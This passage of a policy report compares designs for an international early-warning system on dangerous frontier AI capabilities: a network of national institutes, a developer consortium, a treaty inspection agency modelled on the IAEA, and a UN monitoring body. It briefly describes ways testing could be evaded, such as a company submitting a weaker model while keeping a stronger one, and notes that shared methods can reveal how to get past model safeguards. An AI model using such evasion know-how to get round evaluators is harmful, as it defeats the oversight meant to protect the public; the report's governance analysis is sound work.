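| Who sees the full results | The testing institutes and their governments | The developer, the evaluator and the consortium's staff | The agency and the developer's government | Testers; other states get a published version |
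| Who declares a crossing | Each government for itself | A panel appointed by the members | A board of governments, by vote | An expert panel |
| Who pays | National budgets | Developers' fees, perhaps with grants | Member states, on a fixed scale | The UN budget and voluntary contributions |
| Who is left out | China, and countries with no institute | Developers that don't join, and most governments | Countries that don't ratify | No country, but developers can stay away |

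To compare the designs in practice, suppose an American laboratory has a model that can take over a well-defended company network and plans to release it in six weeks.

### A network of national institutes

The laboratory gives CAISI and AISI a version of the model without safeguards. Both institutes spend two weeks testing it, run an older reference model alongside it to check their set-ups, and compare scores. By the third week they agree that the model is above the warning line, and they draft an alert for the Network's other eight members.

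The cycle is most likely to stall while the institutes wait for the laboratory, and perhaps the American government, to let them send the alert. No public rule sets a deadline for either to answer. If permission takes a month, Kenya and Japan will learn about the model only after its release.

Fixing this through separate agreements between countries would be slow, since ten members make 45 pairs, but governments are still adding such agreements. In November, British and Norwegian ministers undertook to explore exchanging knowledge of advanced models' capabilities and risks, although Norway is not on AISI's list of Network members. Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no legal obligations. A single rule for the whole Network would do more. For example, members could agree that any institute may send the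 others a short alert within 48 hours of a confirmed result, leaving out the developer's technical secrets.

The main argument for this design is that it would use existing testers, some with security clearance, and existing working relationships with laboratories. The Paris signatories also favoured it to some extent, since they named the Network as a way to make results more comparable and left safety standards to national authorities.

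The main argument against having the Network run a shared system is that each government would be judging companies it wants to succeed. An American official might hesitate to announce that the country's leading product is dangerous, and a British one might hesitate to offend a laboratory that could withhold its next model. The Network could reduce this problem by having an institute from a third country review the evidence and publish a dissent if it disagrees. That institute would still need access, which even a close ally can lose, as happened when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

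### A consortium of developers and evaluators

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that both developers and outside evaluators would join. The organisation would coordinate risk evaluations and use them to produce standards. The paper's authors came from universities and policy organisations, and two worked for Apollo Research and SaferAI, which might have become members.

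Part of the case for a central office is administrative. If 8 developers, 12 evaluators and 10 regulators each deal directly with every member of the other two groups, they need 296 relationships. If they all deal with one central office instead, they need 30. The office could also stop five evaluators from running similar hacking tests while nobody tests for biological risks.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one, which gives evaluators who want more work a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could switch to another agency.

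Letting developers choose their evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of missing a real threshold crossing. A developer that hires five and publishes only the most favourable report has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of publishing one that misses the crossing. If a central office assigns one evaluator at random, the chance stays at 20%.

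Under this design, the laboratory in the example submits its model to the consortium's office. The office chooses which risks to test first and assigns an accredited evaluator, who works on the laboratory's servers for two weeks. The evaluator reports to a panel, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the members respond together, for instance by tightening security or delaying similar models, and the office alerts governments.

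The panel's decision is the weakest step. Its members would owe their positions to an organisation partly run by developers, who lose money when the panel confirms a dangerous capability. The members might keep asking for more tests until the release date passes. Two rules would remove much of this risk. The panel should include no current employees of developers, and the office should have to send the evaluator's finding to governments whether or not the panel agrees.

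The consortium's advantage is access to models before release. Developers could agree by contract to submit every model a fixed number of weeks in advance, and a contract doesn't need a parliament's approval. But if developers jointly decided to delay a model, that would raise the competition-law problem that Felstead described. The consortium could avoid this by only running tests and issuing alerts, and leaving decisions about delays to governments.

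In September 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside evaluators, of which only the Alignment Research Center had a publicly known partnership with a developer. By 2026, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular had all tested OpenAI's models. The shortage of evaluators is therefore less severe, but developers still decide which ones to invite.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wanted the consortium to cover a much wider range of harms, including damage to economic systems and human rights violations, which they thought outside evaluators neglected. They may be right, but a body that also studies slow social harms would have to reserve staff time for urgent alerts.

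### An inspection agency created by treaty

The usual model for an inspection agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would similarly help countries share the benefits of AI and check that they enforce safety rules on their own companies.

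The proposal starts with national rules. A company would notify its government before a large training run, and later might have to submit a risk assessment or get approval. The company would also describe its security, report how it uses its largest data centres, and have independent evaluators test the model before release. The agency would grow out of national evaluations and the Network. It would next develop common safeguards, then monitor whether countries comply, and finally try out data centre inspections.

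Belfield proposes access to chips as the incentive for joining. Under a companion treaty, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its national rules. This could work because so few companies make the chips. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The incentive is weakest for the two countries that matter most, since the United States already has the chips and China is trying to make its own.

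In the example, the American laboratory would have notified Washington months earlier, before training began, and Washington would have told the agency. Auditors would have checked that the laboratory's data centres were doing what it had declared. One method Belfield describes is to send a cryptographic question to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with a secret training run may not answer in time. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre were busy with such a run, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). This method would not cover undeclared data centres.

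Six weeks before release, independent evaluators test the model and find that it has crossed the threshold. The agency's inspectors review the tests and report to a board of governments, which votes on whether to declare the threshold crossed. That vote would probably be the weakest step, because it gives governments time to lobby for the outcome they want.

The IAEA's experience in North Korea shows how long such a step can take. Its inspectors first went there in May 1992 and soon found that their samples did not match the plutonium the government had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. On 1 April, almost eleven months after the first inspection, the board declared a breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If AISI's February trend held, the hacking tasks that AI models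 can complete would become about five times longer in eleven months.

### What carries over from nuclear inspection

The IAEA's method for setting inspection intervals is worth copying. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It aims to detect a loss of that size within about the time a government would need to turn the material into a weapon. That is one month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes much more work to make usable in a bomb. An AI agency could likewise test a developer's models every few weeks if its latest model came close to a threshold, and less often if it fell far short.

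Inspectors detect losses of nuclear material with simple bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 30 and has 82 left, 8 kilograms are missing. The same accounting works for AI chips, which are also physical objects, but not for a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The company would count one copy both before and after the theft.

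Inspectors can also miss activities that a government doesn't declare. In the 1980s the IAEA found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had reported, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then asked governments for wider access. An AI company could submit a weaker model for testing and keep a stronger one for its own staff. Inspectors would therefore need to see the company's training records and interview its employees, as well as test the model.

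Belfield assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power. In 2024 he estimated that a training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. He acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if better methods, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for so much computing power in one place. Progress on both is gradual, so inspections could work for the first model to reach a capability but fail for later models that need less computing power to reach it.

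### A scientific or monitoring body linked to the United Nations

The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, similar to the panel that assesses climate research. Its 40 experts summarize the evidence each year. A yearly report can help governments agree on which dangers to test for, but it is too slow to warn them about a particular model.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a cross-border monitoring network, within the UN or a similar framework, in which developers and others would disclose models' capabilities and safety incidents. The network would also organise regular joint tests and publish the results. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and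 the contributors included the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax.

They also propose an emergency mechanism that would let governments jointly suspend dangerous research, block a model's release or restrict its funding if the network identified a potential catastrophe.

In the example, the American laboratory would tell a UN office about its model and offer it for testing. The office would assemble testers from, say, Singapore, Brazil and Kenya, who would test the model for two weeks and report to an expert panel. The panel would alert every member state at once.

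This cycle would probably fail at the start. A UN office would have no legal power over the laboratory, and the laboratory would have to trust testers from many countries with a model that had its safeguards turned off. The laboratory might offer only the public version, or nothing. The office could test an openly downloadable model such as Kimi K3 without permission, but only after its weights were public.

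A UN body would be better at reaching countries that other designs leave out. Africa has less than 1% of the most powerful supercomputers, according to the World Internet Conference's report. Relative to income, AI chips can cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed ones. Few of these countries will be able to run large tests themselves, but all of them have hospitals and power companies that need advice. A UN office could translate an alert, adapt it to the software that local hospitals use, and answer questions from officials who have no AI specialists.

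World Internet Conference contributors recognise that negotiations between many countries usually take years, while AI changes from month to month. A UN office could avoid this delay if its founding rules let it send alerts without asking member states each time. Giving it the power to stop research would be much harder. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them, and probably would to protect their own laboratories.

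### The test-ban network, and why software is different

A global monitoring system can work before the treaty behind it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it. Even so, its organisation in Vienna has built about nine-tenths of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles and gases.

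When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, member states received the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. A station in Japan detected radioactive gases consistent with a nuclear explosion 55 days later. Seismic stations can quickly show that something exploded, but confirming that it was nuclear often requires other evidence.

The organisation sends the same data to every member state, and each government decides for itself whether a country has broken the treaty. This arrangement would suit AI. A small central office could circulate test results in a standard format within a day and leave governments to decide whether a model was too dangerous. The alert would not need a board vote, so a government that disliked the result couldn't delay it.

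Under this arrangement, governments that receive the same data can still disagree about it. Inspectors could settle some disagreements by visiting the site, but the treaty allows visits only after it enters into force and only if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. Similarly, an AI office without a treaty could report that two institutes had measured a dangerous ability, but it could not force a laboratory to let in a third institute.

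A more basic problem with the comparison to nuclear test monitoring is that a model gives off no detectable signal when it acquires a dangerous ability. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, even if the government responsible wants to keep it secret. An AI developer may not know about a model's dangerous ability until someone runs the right test, and outsiders learn nothing unless the developer gives them access or releases the model.

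The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant shows how much it matters that other countries can detect a danger for themselves. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told other countries nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation two days later. Within months, governments had agreed a convention that requires countries to report at once any nuclear accident that could affect their neighbours. A country that stays silent now has to expect its neighbours to detect the radiation, but a government that kept quiet about a dangerous AI model would run much less risk of discovery.

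Training a frontier model leaves physical traces, such as chip purchases, new power lines and waste heat. Satellites and electricity records could show that a company has built a very large data centre, but not whether the company is training a model that designs vaccines or one that attacks power stations. Further training of an existing model may leave no visible trace. Institutes could use physical monitoring to decide which developers to ask, but somebody would still have to test the model.

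Without such a signal, an AI early-warning system would have to rely on reporting laws and whistleblowers. The Paris signatories promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which may turn out to be one of the declaration's more useful parts.

### Money, staff and independence

The test-ban organisation costs roughly $130 million a year, much of it for monitoring stations in remote places. An AI office wouldn't need these stations, so it could be much smaller. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an American office to handle reports would need 15 staff and $8 million a year, which gives a rough lower limit. Testing would cost extra, mainly because tests such as Zero Energy go out of date quickly.

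Anyone who funds an AI agency can put pressure on it. If the agency used the UN's current scale of contributions, the United States would pay 22% and China about 20%. Either could damage the agency by withholding its share. Spreading the cost more evenly would protect the agency, but smaller countries could object that they were paying to police dangers created by American and Chinese companies.

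A levy on developers would answer that objection. Each could pay in proportion to the computing it used for training, so a developer with 30% of the total would pay $15 million towards a $50 million budget. To keep developers from buying influence, the levy would have to stay the same whatever the tests found, and no developer could choose its tester. Governments might still need to fund the office's core staff so the office could keep running if a large developer refused to pay.

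The office may find it harder to hire good testers than to raise money. People who can judge whether a model has found a new way to break into an operating system can usually earn much more at a laboratory. Laboratories could lend staff to the office, but these people would soon return to an employer with an interest in the results. A sensible rule would bar them from working on their own company's models and its closest competitors' unreleased ones. An international office would also face pressure to spread jobs among nationalities, which could increase trust but make it harder to hire people with rare skills.

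Governments can also interfere with staffing. Countries may reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. An AI treaty could limit this by letting a government object to a tester only for stated security reasons and requiring a replacement of equal skill within days.

### Whether China should join

China's absence from the Network is a serious gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is only months behind American models at hacking, and its weights are public. A Chinese institute that worked with the Network might have tested the model before publication, when Moonshot could still have delayed the release. Chinese officials may also see a warning produced entirely by American allies as an excuse for more export controls.

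There are two main arguments against letting China join the Network. First, members exchange methods that can reveal how to get past a model's safeguards, and China's government could pass these to its own hackers. Second, the United States sees the Network partly as a counter to authoritarian influence and might leave if China joined. Gaining China but losing the United States would leave the Network worse off in the short run, since most new dangers will appear first in American models.

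Chinese institutes could start as partial members by taking part in tests of published models with published questions, including the blind comparisons that laboratories use to check each other's measurements. This would show whether their results were reliable without giving them anything secret. If it went well, the two sides could exchange alerts about models that were close to publication. It is less clear which Chinese institution would take part, since several do this kind of work. One candidate is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which helped produce the World Internet Conference report.

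China may also prefer an organisation of its own design. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could become a rival to the Network. The two groups could still warn each other if their alerts used the same format, much as allied and rival countries both send data to the test-ban organisation. But governments would be slower to believe an alert from the other group if its testers had never worked with theirs.

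### What the main governments might accept

The American government is the biggest obstacle to a treaty agency. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Trump also opposed strong regulation in November 2026, on the day he met Xi. But the United States has remained in the Network, tests Chinese models with Britain and has agreed to an incident channel with China. It seems willing to exchange information as long as nobody else can give its companies orders.

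Xi Jinping has called for more coordination on AI's safety risks, and China favours a larger role for the UN. That position commits China to little as long as the UN has no power to inspect laboratories. A better test of China's intentions would be whether it lets foreign institutes examine a Chinese model before release, and no Chinese proposal clearly offers this.

American laboratories have gone further than their government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris declaration, in which developers promise to disclose models' capabilities and known risks. They also agreed to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company considerable room to refuse. A company may also be unable to keep the promise if the government restricts exports of the model, as it did over the summer.

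France wants a shared alert system but has not proposed an agency to run it. After the Paris meeting, President Emmanuel Macron set out three priorities: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, about 50 people attended the meeting, including heads of government and leaders of major laboratories.

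Britain hopes to bring the American and Chinese governments into the same agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global deal on AI during the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes all six large countries missing from the September statement.

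The G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff, so it couldn't run a warning system. But its members could agree to each name an office to receive alerts, use a common format and acknowledge every message within a day. The United States could accept this without giving up control of its companies, and China could take part without joining the Network. Countries that also want inspections or a power to convene states could agree to these among themselves, but the rules would not bind American or Chinese laboratories without their governments' consent.
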